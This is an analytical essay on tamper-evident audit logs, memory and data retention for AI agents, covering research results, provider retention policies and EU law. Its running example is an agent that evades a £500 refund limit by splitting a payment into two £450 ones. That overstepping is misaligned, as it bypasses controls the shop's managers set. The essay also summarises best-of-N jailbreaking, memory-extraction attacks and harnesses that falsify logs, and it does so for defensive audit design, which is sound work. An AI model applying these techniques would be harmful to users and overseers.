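Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These estimates combine computation measured on a test network with assumed prices. Smaller batches shorten the time in which an attacker can rewrite recent events, but they cost more.

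The shop probably doesn't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and a time-stamping service may be simpler when both sides have agreed on one. They recommend a public blockchain for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed on anyone to trust.

If the shop loses the events and has no backup, the anchor proves only that a log once existed. The shop might also delay an anchor until it knows whether it has anything to hide, so somebody has to check that anchors arrive on time.

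### The five dimensions of auditability

An unaltered log may still be useless to an auditor. In *Auditable Agents*, published in April 2026, Nian and colleagues list five dimensions that an audit depends on. For the split refund, they come down to these questions:

| Dimension | Question about order 4471 |
| --- | --- |
| Action recoverability | Does the log contain both payments, with their amounts? |
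| Lifecycle coverage | Does it also contain the earlier denial? |
| Policy checkability | Does it have every detail needed to apply the refund rule? |
| Responsibility attribution | Can the auditor trace the payments to an agent, a clerk and any manager involved? |
| Evidence integrity | Could someone have changed the log unnoticed? |

Hash chains and signatures help mainly with the last one. Nian and colleagues grade integrity from level 0, with no protection, through append-only and hash-chained logs to level 3, where the log is signed. The scale should have a further level for logs anchored with an outside party, because a log signed with the shop's own key would reach level 3 even though the shop could rebuild and re-sign it.

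Nian and colleagues report a median overhead of 8.3 milliseconds per tool call to show that keeping good records adds little delay. The figure comes from *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026), which describes a system that checks tool calls before they run and keeps a signed, chained log. Yuan and colleagues measured 1,000 calls on a local installation. Their timing covers the whole checking process, which includes extracting the call's contents, sending them to a server and back, classifying the risk and applying the rules. Most of the overhead therefore has little to do with hashing.

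### Recording what the agent had read

None of this shows an auditor what was in the agent's context when it split the refund. This may be the most important gap in a log that also serves as memory, and Shah and Kathrotia address it directly in their November 2026 paper. Whenever the harness assembles a context, it adds a chained entry with hashes of the rule files, tool descriptions and memories it included. The entry also records why the harness admitted each memory.

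Suppose the entry for 3 December contains the hash of a memory. The auditor hashes the sentence "Refunds above £500 fail, but £450 works" from the memory store and gets the same value, so the harness recorded that exact sentence as part of the agent's context. The auditor can check in the same way whether the agent received version 4 of the refund rule or an older one.

An agent can have a rule in its context with nothing to enforce it. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of instruction files for coding agents in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness. They therefore also record which control, if any, enforces each rule.

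With the full records, Shah and Kathrotia traced 98.3% of 120 deliberately faulty runs to the step where the fault began, but only 48.3% without the links between texts and their sources.

A hash cannot be turned back into text, so someone must also keep the original memory. With Anthropic's Managed Agents, for example, an old version of a memory may disappear after 30 days, and an auditor would then have no text to check against the hash. If a memory is short and predictable, an outsider could guess the text and confirm the guess by hashing it. Shah and Kathrotia suggest adding a secret key to the hash calculation for sensitive entries.

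The hash also can't prove that the memory influenced the agent, which might have split the refund anyway. Testing that would require rerunning the task several times with and without the memory.

### What the cost figures measure

Shah and Kathrotia say that chained action logs take about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. They take both numbers from Agent Flight Recorder, whose detailed results show that these totals include plain logging. Plain logging alone took 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the complete system added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. The extra bytes come mostly from the more detailed event format.

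| Figure | Origin | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 48 microseconds, 512 bytes | Bindschaedler and colleagues | Recording one event, including the part a plain log would need |
| 8.3 milliseconds | Yuan and colleagues | Intercepting and checking one tool call |
| 12.5 microseconds, 499 bytes | Shah and Kathrotia | One context-assembly entry |
| 81.6 microseconds, 530 bytes | Shah and Kathrotia | One compaction entry, without checks by a model |
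| 174 microseconds | *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* | All checks on a request with one tool call |

The times are medians, except for the last, which is an average. They come from different machines and workloads, so they can't be used to rank the systems. All are tiny compared with a model call, which usually takes seconds. In Agent Flight Recorder, an occasional event takes longer because completing a batch and signing its anchor takes about 30 milliseconds, though the system could do this in the background.

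The log of a single run takes little storage. Shah and Kathrotia estimate half a megabyte for a run with 1,000 entries. A company with a million such runs a day would add half a terabyte daily, not counting the full texts behind the hashes, which an auditor also needs.

### Missing events, false entries and bad summaries

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues prove that no amount of signing can show that a log is complete. If an agent's December log lists two refunds, the entries, signatures and anchors are the same whether the agent made only those two or also made a third that it never logged. An auditor who sees nothing else cannot tell which happened.

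Numbering log entries can expose some omissions. In *HANSARD* (2026), components outside the agent number every model call, tool call, message between agents, memory write and delegation. If entry 19 directly follows entry 17, an auditor knows that an entry is missing. This works only for routes that those components observe, so an agent that pays a customer through an unobserved route leaves no gap in the numbering.

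A hash chain also can't detect entries that were false when they were written. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to aider, a coding agent, and made its harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 records passed verification, as they should have, because nobody had changed them after the harness wrote them.

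Dai and colleagues also found unplanned gaps in the logs. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model asked for several at once, the harness refused the reply and recorded neither the request nor the refusal. With one model, the logs of 19 of 28 runs were missing refused replies, most of which asked for several calls at once or had an invalid argument. An auditor looking for blocked actions would have found no sign of these refusals.

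Careful reading misses many altered records. When researchers altered one place in each of 115 records, the model that best told altered records from clean ones flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Human readers, by majority vote, caught 37% of the altered records.

Comparing the record with a separate one worked much better. The researchers made the separate record from outside the harness, logging the traffic between harness and model and the processes and file changes on the machine. They fixed their comparison rules before collecting 84 new runs. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the unaltered records, though it did find more of SWE-agent's missing entries.

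The outside log needs to cover actions as well as messages. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before reporting it to the model, so the message log recorded the same false result. In all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, the process log still showed it. For a refund, the payment company's record would provide the same check. The experiments used coding tasks of at most seven minutes and a cooperative operator, so the detection rates may not carry over to other agents.

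A chain can't make a summary accurate either. If "Refunds above £500 fail" goes into a chained memory, the auditor can verify that nobody changed the sentence, but the sentence still omits the manager. Such omissions seem to be common. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which systems that compact an agent's context kept only 17% of the user's constraints on average.

Their own harness records which order numbers and similar details a summary keeps, and stores a link to the full transcript. Software can easily spot a missing order number. A condition that disappears through rewording usually takes a model to notice, and that model can make mistakes too. (Checking a remembered approval against the system that issued it, as PoEM does for safety checks, avoids relying on the summary.)

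### One log with several views, or separate records

Designers disagree about whether auditors and agents should share a log. Nakajima's ActiveGraph uses one log for both, as does *ESAA-Conversational* (2026), a memory system for coding agents. Its event log is the authoritative record, and any memories, summaries or search indexes are views that a developer can rebuild from it.

This helps when a memory is wrong. If the refund agent has learned that "£450 works", the shop can trace that sentence to its log entries, fix the process that wrote it and build a new memory without changing the evidence. If the log and the memory were unconnected, the shop might have to guess where the sentence came from. But if the harness never records the denial in the shared log, the auditor can't find it and the agent can't learn from it.

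Context, which sells an agent platform, argues in *Two records of every action* (2026) for storing permission decisions and model calls separately. It writes permission decisions to an audit log before an action proceeds, and afterwards records each model call, with the prompt and the reply, in another database. The audit log is small and needs strict ordering, while the record of model calls is enormous. Separating them keeps a fault in one from damaging the other, and lets a company delete prompts sooner than permission decisions.

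These are good engineering reasons, although the company is describing its own product and gives no measurements. Context's comparison of the two records to two witnesses goes too far, because the same company's platform writes both. The records protect against a broken database much better than against a platform that misreports what happened.

Auditors also need a reliable way to match separate records. In one case that Zhao and colleagues constructed, an email's log entry lacks the shared identifier and the authorisation server has lost its log for that hour, so the auditor can't determine whether anyone approved the email. A full second record also takes up space. The outside log that Dai and colleagues kept had to be at least 1.08 times the size of the records it checked.

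The number of parties writing the records matters more than the number of databases holding them. The shop could use one detailed session log as the source of its agent's memory and have the payment gateway keep its own small record. Zhao and colleagues recommend limiting such a record to the fields that the rule requires, which for refunds might be the order, amount, rule version, decision and a shared identifier. The shop would anchor both and regularly compare them to find payments that appear in only one.

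## How long to keep logs: Anthropic's thirty-day rule and the OpenAI court order

A signed hash of the refund agent's log is little use to an auditor once nobody has the log itself. Auditors rarely know in advance which entries will matter, so they would prefer to keep the full text of every log. But an agent's log may contain a customer's address, illness or debts, and keeping it longer puts the customer's privacy at greater risk. Someone can steal the log, misuse it or demand it in court for as long as it exists.

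Some business customers avoid this risk by negotiating zero data retention, under which an AI provider doesn't keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models. A year earlier, a US court had ordered OpenAI to keep chats its users had deleted.

### Thirty days, even for customers who had zero

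The thirty-day rule took effect on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps these models' prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offers them, including the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. The rule also applies to later models with similar capabilities. By November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos.

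Anthropic's thirty-day rule affected organisations with zero retention, which had to accept 30 days of retention or use an older model. Most customers lost nothing, because Anthropic already retained their data for a time.

Anthropic's reason is that some misuse is visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets past the model's safeguards. If each variation independently has a chance p of working, the chance that at least one of n variations works is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or about 92% when p is 0.5% and n is 500. A filter could recognise the series by comparing stored requests, but if it discarded each request after checking it, it would have only one odd prompt to assess at a time.

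An attack can also consist of requests that each look innocent, as in the split refund. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives another example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one about remote access or which security tools might detect it.

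### Who can read the stored conversations

By default, nobody at Anthropic can read stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for example after an automated system has flagged it for potential harm. Anthropic records every access in a log that it calls "tamper-proof" and says reviewers cannot suppress or change. The log guards against a reviewer hiding improper access, but not by itself against Anthropic, which could rewrite it just as a shop can rebuild its own hash chain. Eligible organisations can also get audit logs of access to their data.

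Thirty days isn't always the limit. Anthropic keeps a conversation for longer if its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires it. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the periods in its general commercial terms:

| Data | How long Anthropic keeps it |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary API prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days |
| Prompts and outputs flagged as breaking its usage policy | Up to 2 years |
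| Safety scores for flagged chats | Up to 7 years |
| Data a customer submits with feedback | 5 years |

For ordinary models, 30 days is the maximum retention period, while *Covered Models* describes it as a minimum. A safety score can be kept five years longer than the conversation it describes, so someone who disputes the score in year three may find that the conversation has been deleted.

### Objections and a partial retreat

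The day after the release, Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over data retention* (2026) cited a report in The Verge that Microsoft was restricting its staff's use of the model because of the rule. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* objected that the rule overrode agreements customers had already negotiated and that they could not opt out.

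Regulated companies had more specific problems, which Anthropic later described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. A company that lets another vendor hold sensitive data may have to notify all its own customers and change its contracts. Rules also limit who may see some information, such as privileged legal material, so a company may be unable to let even a few Anthropic reviewers look at it.

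In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't do the same. But it called the rule "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

Competitors didn't follow. On 19 August, in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Automated checks look for patterns across a customer's conversations, which stay on the customer's own infrastructure or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that only the customer holds. If the checks find a risk, OpenAI learns its category and severity but doesn't see the conversation. (Even zero retention has an exception. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them.)

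About two weeks later Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the system entered public beta in November. When it detects a threat, it produces a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or responses, and the customer's security team investigates. Checks across sessions do seem necessary. Pogorelec cites a case from Anthropic's September threat report in which an AI agent attacking about 50 organisations kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

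| Arrangement | Who stores the conversations | Who can read a flagged one | Who receives the alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic or the cloud provider | Approved reviewers | Anthropic |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, if it chooses | The customer's staff | The customer |
| Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys | The customer's staff | The customer in full, OpenAI in outline |

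Anthropic's September announcement added an exception to the 30-day retention rule, which is still the default for all six covered models. Eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention for their own internal applications until the new system is ready for them, though Anthropic can withdraw this. The original June wording had no such exemption. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) treats the announcement as a reversal, and its headline overstates the change.

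Willing is right that buyers should ask what "zero" covers. A provider might delete prompts and responses but keep metadata, technical logs or safety signals, and any of these could reveal something about a customer.

Moving the conversations to the customer's storage is better for privacy, but it removes a copy that the customer didn't control. If someone suspects the shop itself of hiding split refunds, an auditor would have to get the agent's prompts from the shop. If Anthropic had also kept a copy, the auditor could have compared the two, at least for a month. Similarly, alerts that go only to the customer work well against a thief who has stolen the shop's credentials, but much less well if the shop's own security team is involved.

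### The order to keep deleted chats

Anthropic chose its retention period for its own safety work, but OpenAI had much less choice in the copyright case that the New York Times and other news publishers brought against it. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's output logs, which might contain passages from their articles, and in January 2025 they complained that OpenAI was deleting some of the logs.

At first the court refused to order OpenAI to keep everything. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang instead asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that users had requested these deletions and that many privacy laws provide for them. By May, it still hadn't told the court whether it would preserve the chats without an order, and the publishers had supplied figures suggesting that a significant number had been deleted.

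On 13 May 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output log data that it would otherwise delete from then on. The order applied even when a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it. The court refused to reconsider or narrow the order days later, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

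OpenAI told users that the order affected its Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as API customers without a zero-retention agreement. It didn't affect Enterprise or Edu customers, or API customers using zero retention. OpenAI had no stored conversations to preserve for the zero-retention customers, so they were better protected than customers who relied on a promise to delete, which a court can suspend.

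In August, the court approved a plan for OpenAI to sample some of the chats marked for deletion, as MLex's *OpenAI, news outlets' plan to sample chat data approved by US judge* (2025) reported. The two sides then agreed to end the general duty. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, ended it as of 26 September 2025, with some exceptions:

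- OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.
- It also had to go on preserving output logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains that the publishers had named, wherever the requests came from. Most of the domains look like news sites.

After the order ended, OpenAI could therefore still have in its segregated store a chat that someone in Ohio with no part in the lawsuit had deleted in June 2025. OpenAI no longer had to keep such a chat from someone in Paris.

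### Twenty million conversations

The next dispute was over whether the publishers could read the chats. In November 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to give them 20 million conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that OpenAI would comply for the time being but was appealing because it disputed the data's relevance. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The wider litigation was still pending in November 2026, according to Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*.

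OpenAI describes the conversations as a random sample of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024, excluding business and API customers. The latest chats predate the preservation order by about six months. OpenAI had presumably kept most of them so that users could return to them, and they later became evidence for publishers that had no part in the conversations.

OpenAI said it would first remove names, passwords and other identifying details, and would push for the publishers to view the data only in a secure environment. These measures help, but a detailed account of an illness, a divorce and a job in a small town can identify someone without a name. Agent logs would be harder to anonymize than chats, because tool results contain addresses, order numbers and whole documents, and an auditor may need some of those details to follow what the agent did.

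Critics also blamed OpenAI for having so much data to hand over. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argued in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) that a company serious about privacy wouldn't collect all this data or keep it longer than it needs. This principle, called data minimisation, is a good argument against keeping chats that nobody uses, but a weaker one against keeping an agent's log, because one reason to keep the log is to check on the agent later.

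A court could likewise order Anthropic to keep conversations it still holds for longer than 30 days, because Anthropic's rule has an exception for data that the law requires it to keep. With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a litigant would presumably have to seek the conversations from the customer instead.

### One customer's data in another customer's run

A stored log stays private as long as nobody opens it. But once a harness uses the log as memory, the agent brings old text into new conversations, possibly with different people.

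In *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) tested how much an outsider could extract from an agent's memory. They attacked two agents running on GPT-4o, one that answered questions about health records and one that shopped online. Each agent stored 200 earlier user requests and retrieved the most similar ones as examples for each new task. The researchers could only send ordinary messages, so they asked the agent to repeat the retrieved examples in a form that suited its normal work, such as typing them into the shop's search box.

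With 30 messages, researchers extracted 50 of the 200 stored requests from the health agent and 26 from the shopping agent. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one might refuse more often. But the attack depends on all users sharing one memory, a design choice that a better model doesn't change.

An agent's memory can also leak personal details without an attacker. For *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) built artificial user profiles, each with more than 100 personal details, and gave models tasks for which some details were necessary and others inappropriate. A message to a landlord might need the user's income but not a diagnosis. As the number of tasks rose from 1 to 40, the share of details that GPT-5 had revealed inappropriately rose from 0.1% to 9.6%. It reached 25.1% when the researchers ran each prompt five times. A leak rate that seems negligible in a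 single run can therefore become serious in an agent used every day.

The refund agent might save a lesson like "A manager approved £620 for a customer who was in hospital and missed the return date", then repeat it to the next customer with a late return as an example of when the shop makes exceptions. The shop could keep personal details in a separate memory for each customer and allow only general rules, such as "Managers can approve late returns", into the memory that every run shares. The harness should enforce this separation by controlling which memories each run can open, because an instruction not to reveal other customers' details works only if the model follows it every time.

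### Three clocks for one refund

Suppose the shop runs its own harness on a covered Claude model and keeps its audit logs for 90 days. On 12 November the gateway denies the £900 refund, and an agent later writes the lesson "Refunds above £500 fail, but £450 works". The three copies then expire at different times:

| Copy | Who sets the period | When the copy from 12 November expires |
| --- | --- | --- |
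| The provider's prompts and outputs | Anthropic, unless the law requires longer | About 12 December, or at once with zero retention |
| The shop's audit log | The shop, within the law | 10 February |
| The lesson in the agent's memory | Whoever maintains the memory | No set date |

The provider's copy is the least useful to the shop, because Anthropic keeps it to detect misuse of its models and a month is a short time to find a fault in refunds. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026) advises companies to save the assembled context in their own storage just before each call to the model. If storage is tight, it recommends prioritising retrieved documents and memory entries, which change between runs and are hard to reconstruct. Saving the context matters even more with zero retention, since the provider has no copy.

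Logs can be deleted before anyone finds the problem. If an agent splits the refund on 3 December and the shop's accountant notices on 21 March, the audit entries for both payments will already have been deleted on 3 March. The payment company can probably still confirm the two £450 payments, but not the earlier denial that made them suspicious. Logs should therefore be kept for at least as long as the shop usually takes to discover this kind of fault, plus enough time for someone to stop the deletion.

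A memory can also last longer than the log needed to verify it. Suppose another agent reads the lesson on 20 January, before the shop raises its limit, and splits a second refund. On 21 March, the log for 20 January still exists and shows that the agent read the lesson. But the log that the lesson was based on expired on 10 February, so the auditor can't check where "£450 works" came from.

If s is the date of the original entry, u the last date on which an agent uses the lesson, and D the delay before someone discovers the problem, the shop needs to keep the entry for at least

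(u − s) + D

days. Here that is 69 + 60, or 129 days. A lesson without an end date has no limit on u, so no fixed retention period for the log is guaranteed to be long enough.

The shop could delete each lesson 60 days after the entry it came from. If problems take up to 60 days to discover, 120 days of logs would then be enough. The agent would forget some useful things and have to relearn them, but this matters little for a refund limit that it can look up anyway. Or the shop could follow Shah and Kathrotia's advice and keep the source entry for as long as the lesson. That suits lessons that took a lot of work to learn, but a customer's data could then stay in the log for years if the lesson remains in use. To limit this, the shop could keep only the order number, amount, rule version and decision, and delete the customer's messages on the normal date.

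Deleting the log, on schedule or at the customer's request, doesn't protect the customer if a lesson, summary or search index still contains the same details. The shop can reliably find and erase all of these only if it recorded which log entries each one came from. Auditors can use the same records to verify a memory.

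## European law on keeping, reusing and erasing logs

Retention rules like Anthropic's must comply with the law, and two European Union laws matter most for agent logs. From December 2027, the AI Act will require some organisations to keep logs for a minimum period. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies to agent logs, limits how organisations use personal data and how long they keep it.

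### Automatic logs, kept for six months

The logging duties cover only "high-risk" systems, such as software for sorting job applications and scoring borrowers. The main rule, *Article 12* (European Commission, online copy), requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help show when a system may pose a risk or has changed substantially. They must also support monitoring by the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and by the deployer, which uses it.

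Article 12 lists specific log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Providers of other systems must decide for themselves which events are relevant. Denied actions would often be relevant because they can show that an agent is attempting something risky, but Article 12 doesn't mention them. Changes to an agent's memory are probably relevant too, because a bad lesson stored there can alter the agent's behaviour as much as a software update can.

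Article 12 doesn't require a tamper-evident log. A plain file that an administrator could edit would fit its wording, as long as the system wrote to it automatically. The Act's separate cybersecurity rules may lead providers to protect their logs better, and harmonised standards, which are technical standards companies can follow to show compliance, may add detail. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one such standard had appeared by the time of the update, and it covers quality management.

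Deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Other EU or national law, especially data protection law, can change that period. Providers have the same minimum, according to *Article 19*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the rule. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

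Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control. With a hosted agent, the log may be on the platform's servers while the customer decides when to delete it, so the platform and the customer might each have some control. A deployer would be wise to export its own copy. If it relied on the prompts that Anthropic stores for 30 days, it would fall about five months short. It also couldn't let its harness replace the only copy of a log with a summary after a week, even if the summary was useful as memory.

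### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

The logging duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect six days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the delay to late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. It did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26, but the Commission can limit Articles 12 and 19 for products whose own safety law already gives equivalent protection.

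A system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Few agents stay unchanged for long, and replacing the underlying model would plausibly count as a significant change. It's less clear whether a year of lessons accumulated in the agent's memory would count, because they change what the agent does without changing the provider's design.

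### Whether the refund agent is high-risk

The Act classifies agents by their use, as it does other AI systems. The 2026 amendment mentions "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems, but this doesn't make agents high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives exam scoring, recruitment, credit scoring and safety components in transport as examples of high-risk uses. A shop's refund agent resembles none of these and is probably not high-risk, so the shop would have no duty under these articles to keep the agent's logs.

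This could change if the shop used the logs, which identify the clerk behind each request, in an AI system that rated clerks on their refunds. That system would probably count as a tool for managing workers, which is a high-risk use. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the Commission would treat agents that supply data to a decision-making system as part of that system. If the refund agent supplied data to the ratings system, both could become high-risk.

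Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an agent counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Banning those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. A customer that adapts a general-purpose agent for a high-risk purpose can become subject to the provider's duties. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

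### What the GDPR adds

Suppose the shop also sells to customers in Ireland. The GDPR then applies to their data in the agent's log, whether or not the agent is high-risk. Four of its rules matter most here:

| Rule | What it requires | In the refund log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose limitation | Collect data for stated purposes and don't use it in ways incompatible with them | A customer's reason for a refund can't become marketing data just because it is in the log |
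| Data minimisation | Use only the data that the purpose needs | The auditor needs the amount and the rule, but seldom the customer's full message |
| Storage limitation | Keep data in identifiable form no longer than the purpose needs | The shop needs a reason for each retention period |
| Right to erasure | Delete a person's data on request in certain cases, such as when the purpose no longer needs it | The shop may have to remove a customer's details from the log and the memory |

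Each use of the data also needs a legal basis, such as a contract with the person, a legal obligation, or a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on the person.

datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging Under the EU AI Act* describes the six-month minimum for high-risk systems as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. But Article 26 of the AI Act is subject to data protection law, and the GDPR's right to erasure in turn has an exception for data that another law requires an organisation to keep. This probably means that a deployer may refuse to erase what it needs to meet the logging duty, but that the duty doesn't justify keeping every word a customer typed.

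The shop has no such baseline for its refund agent, so it has to justify its own period. The 129 days calculated in the previous section would be a good starting point, because it is based on how long the shop takes to discover a problem.

### Turning a legally required log into memory

If the refund agent had been high-risk and the shop had kept the November log because Article 26 required it, that duty would justify storing the entry about the £900 refund and showing it to an auditor. It wouldn't by itself justify giving the entry to an agent as memory, because the shop can meet the duty without doing so.

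The GDPR allows a new use of personal data if it is compatible with the purpose for which the organisation collected the data. Article 6(4) lists what to consider:

- the link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context in which the organisation collected the data, including its relationship with the person
- how sensitive the data is
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards such as encryption or replacing names with codes

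The shop has a reasonable argument that using the data as memory is compatible with the original purpose. It collected the customer's details to deal with a refund, and the log and the memory came later. If the memory helps the agent deal with refunds properly, the purposes are closely linked. The argument is weaker for data that exists only because of the logging duty, such as a record of every attempt a clerk made.

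A 2022 judgment of the Court of Justice supports part of this argument. Digi, a Hungarian internet and television company, had copied customer data into a test database to deal with a technical fault, and kept the copy for well over a year. The court accepted that testing and correcting errors could be compatible with the original purpose of serving those customers, but ruled that a company can't keep such a copy for longer than that work requires. By analogy, the shop might be allowed to make a memory from the log but not to keep the memory indefinitely.

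Lawyers can disagree about whether a compatible use also needs its own legal basis. Recital 50, in the GDPR's explanatory introduction, states that it doesn't. However, a recital can't override the binding articles, and the article on legal obligations covers only processing that is necessary to comply with them. In a 2013 opinion on the GDPR's predecessor, the EU's data protection authorities treated compatibility and a legal basis as separate requirements, both of which an organisation must meet.

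The second view is the safer one to follow, and it costs the shop little. It could rely on its legitimate interest in handling refunds correctly, write down why that interest outweighs the effect on customers, and tell them about the use before it starts. Customers would then have a right to object, which they wouldn't have against processing based on a legal obligation. The answer would still depend on what the memory contains:

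| Memory | Likely position |
| --- | --- |
| "Refunds above £500 need a manager's approval" | Contains no personal data, so the shop can keep it, although it needed a legal basis to analyse the log |
| "A manager still has to decide on the £900 for order 4471", used only for that order | Probably compatible until the shop settles the claim |
| "The customer on order 4471 exaggerates claims" | Hard to justify, because it could harm a customer who doesn't expect the shop to keep such a note |
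| "A manager approved £620 for a customer who was in hospital", used for other customers | If anyone can identify the customer, this is health data and needs a further legal condition, such as explicit consent |
| "Clerk-17 often requests refunds above the limit" | Monitors an employee, so the shop would need a separate justification |

The rules that an agent needs most often are therefore the easiest to reuse lawfully. The shop could remove personal details before copying any text from the log into the memory, which would also prevent the leaks between customers described in the previous section.

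The shop may also have to remove an entry from the agent's memory but keep it in the log. If a customer successfully objects to the use of their data in the memory, the shop must stop using it there, but the legal duty may still require it to keep the original entry. The GDPR has a similar rule, called restriction, for certain cases, such as while the shop checks data whose accuracy the customer disputes. The shop can store restricted data and use it for legal claims, but generally can't use it for anything else without the customer's consent. In both situations, the harness needs a way to hide individual entries from the agent without deleting them.

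### Erasing an entry without breaking the chain

Deleting a customer's name from an old entry in a hash chain makes the log look altered. The shop can avoid this by keeping the personal content out of the chain:

1. When the gateway denies the refund, the shop stores the customer's message m in a separate database, along with a long random value r.
2. It calculates h = H(r, m), where H is the hash function, and puts h in the log entry with the time, rule and decision.
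3. The chain covers the entry, including h. As long as m and r exist, an auditor can recalculate h to check that nobody has changed the message.
4. If the shop has to erase the message, it deletes m and r. The entry doesn't change, so the chain still passes verification.

The random value r prevents anyone from guessing the content and checking the guess against the hash. Suppose the content is only an order number and an amount, with 10,000 possible orders and amounts up to £10,000 in whole pence. That gives about ten billion combinations, which a modern graphics card could hash within minutes to find the match. If the hash also includes a long r, this search becomes impractical once the shop has deleted r.

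The shop could also encrypt each customer's content under a separate key and destroy the key when it has to erase the content. This makes every encrypted copy unreadable, which is useful for backups and write-once storage, where the shop can't easily delete individual items. It works only if no copy of the key survives and the encryption stays secure for as long as the encrypted text exists. It doesn't affect readable copies that the harness has already put in a prompt, a summary or an agent's memory.

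There is still some doubt about whether the law treats this as full erasure. In 2018 France's data protection authority, CNIL, considered similar methods for blockchains and concluded that destroying the key or the secret value came close to the effect of erasure, but left open whether the two were legally equivalent. The remaining hash may also count as personal data if someone can connect it to a person. In a 2025 case between the EU's data protection supervisor and its bank resolution board, the Court of Justice held that coded data can be personal for one holder and not for another, depending on whether each can identify the person. An accountant who holds only the latest hash of the shop's log therefore has a stronger case than the shop for arguing that the hash is not personal data.

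If the entry still contains "order 4471", that number may be a bigger problem than the hash, because the shop can use it to look up who placed the order. An auditor needs the number to connect the denial with the two £450 payments, so deleting it would protect the customer but could hide the split. While the shop has a legal duty to keep the entry, or needs it for a legal claim, it can probably keep the order number and erase the message. Once neither reason applies, it should delete the number too, or the table that links it to a name.

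### The Agent Audit Trail draft

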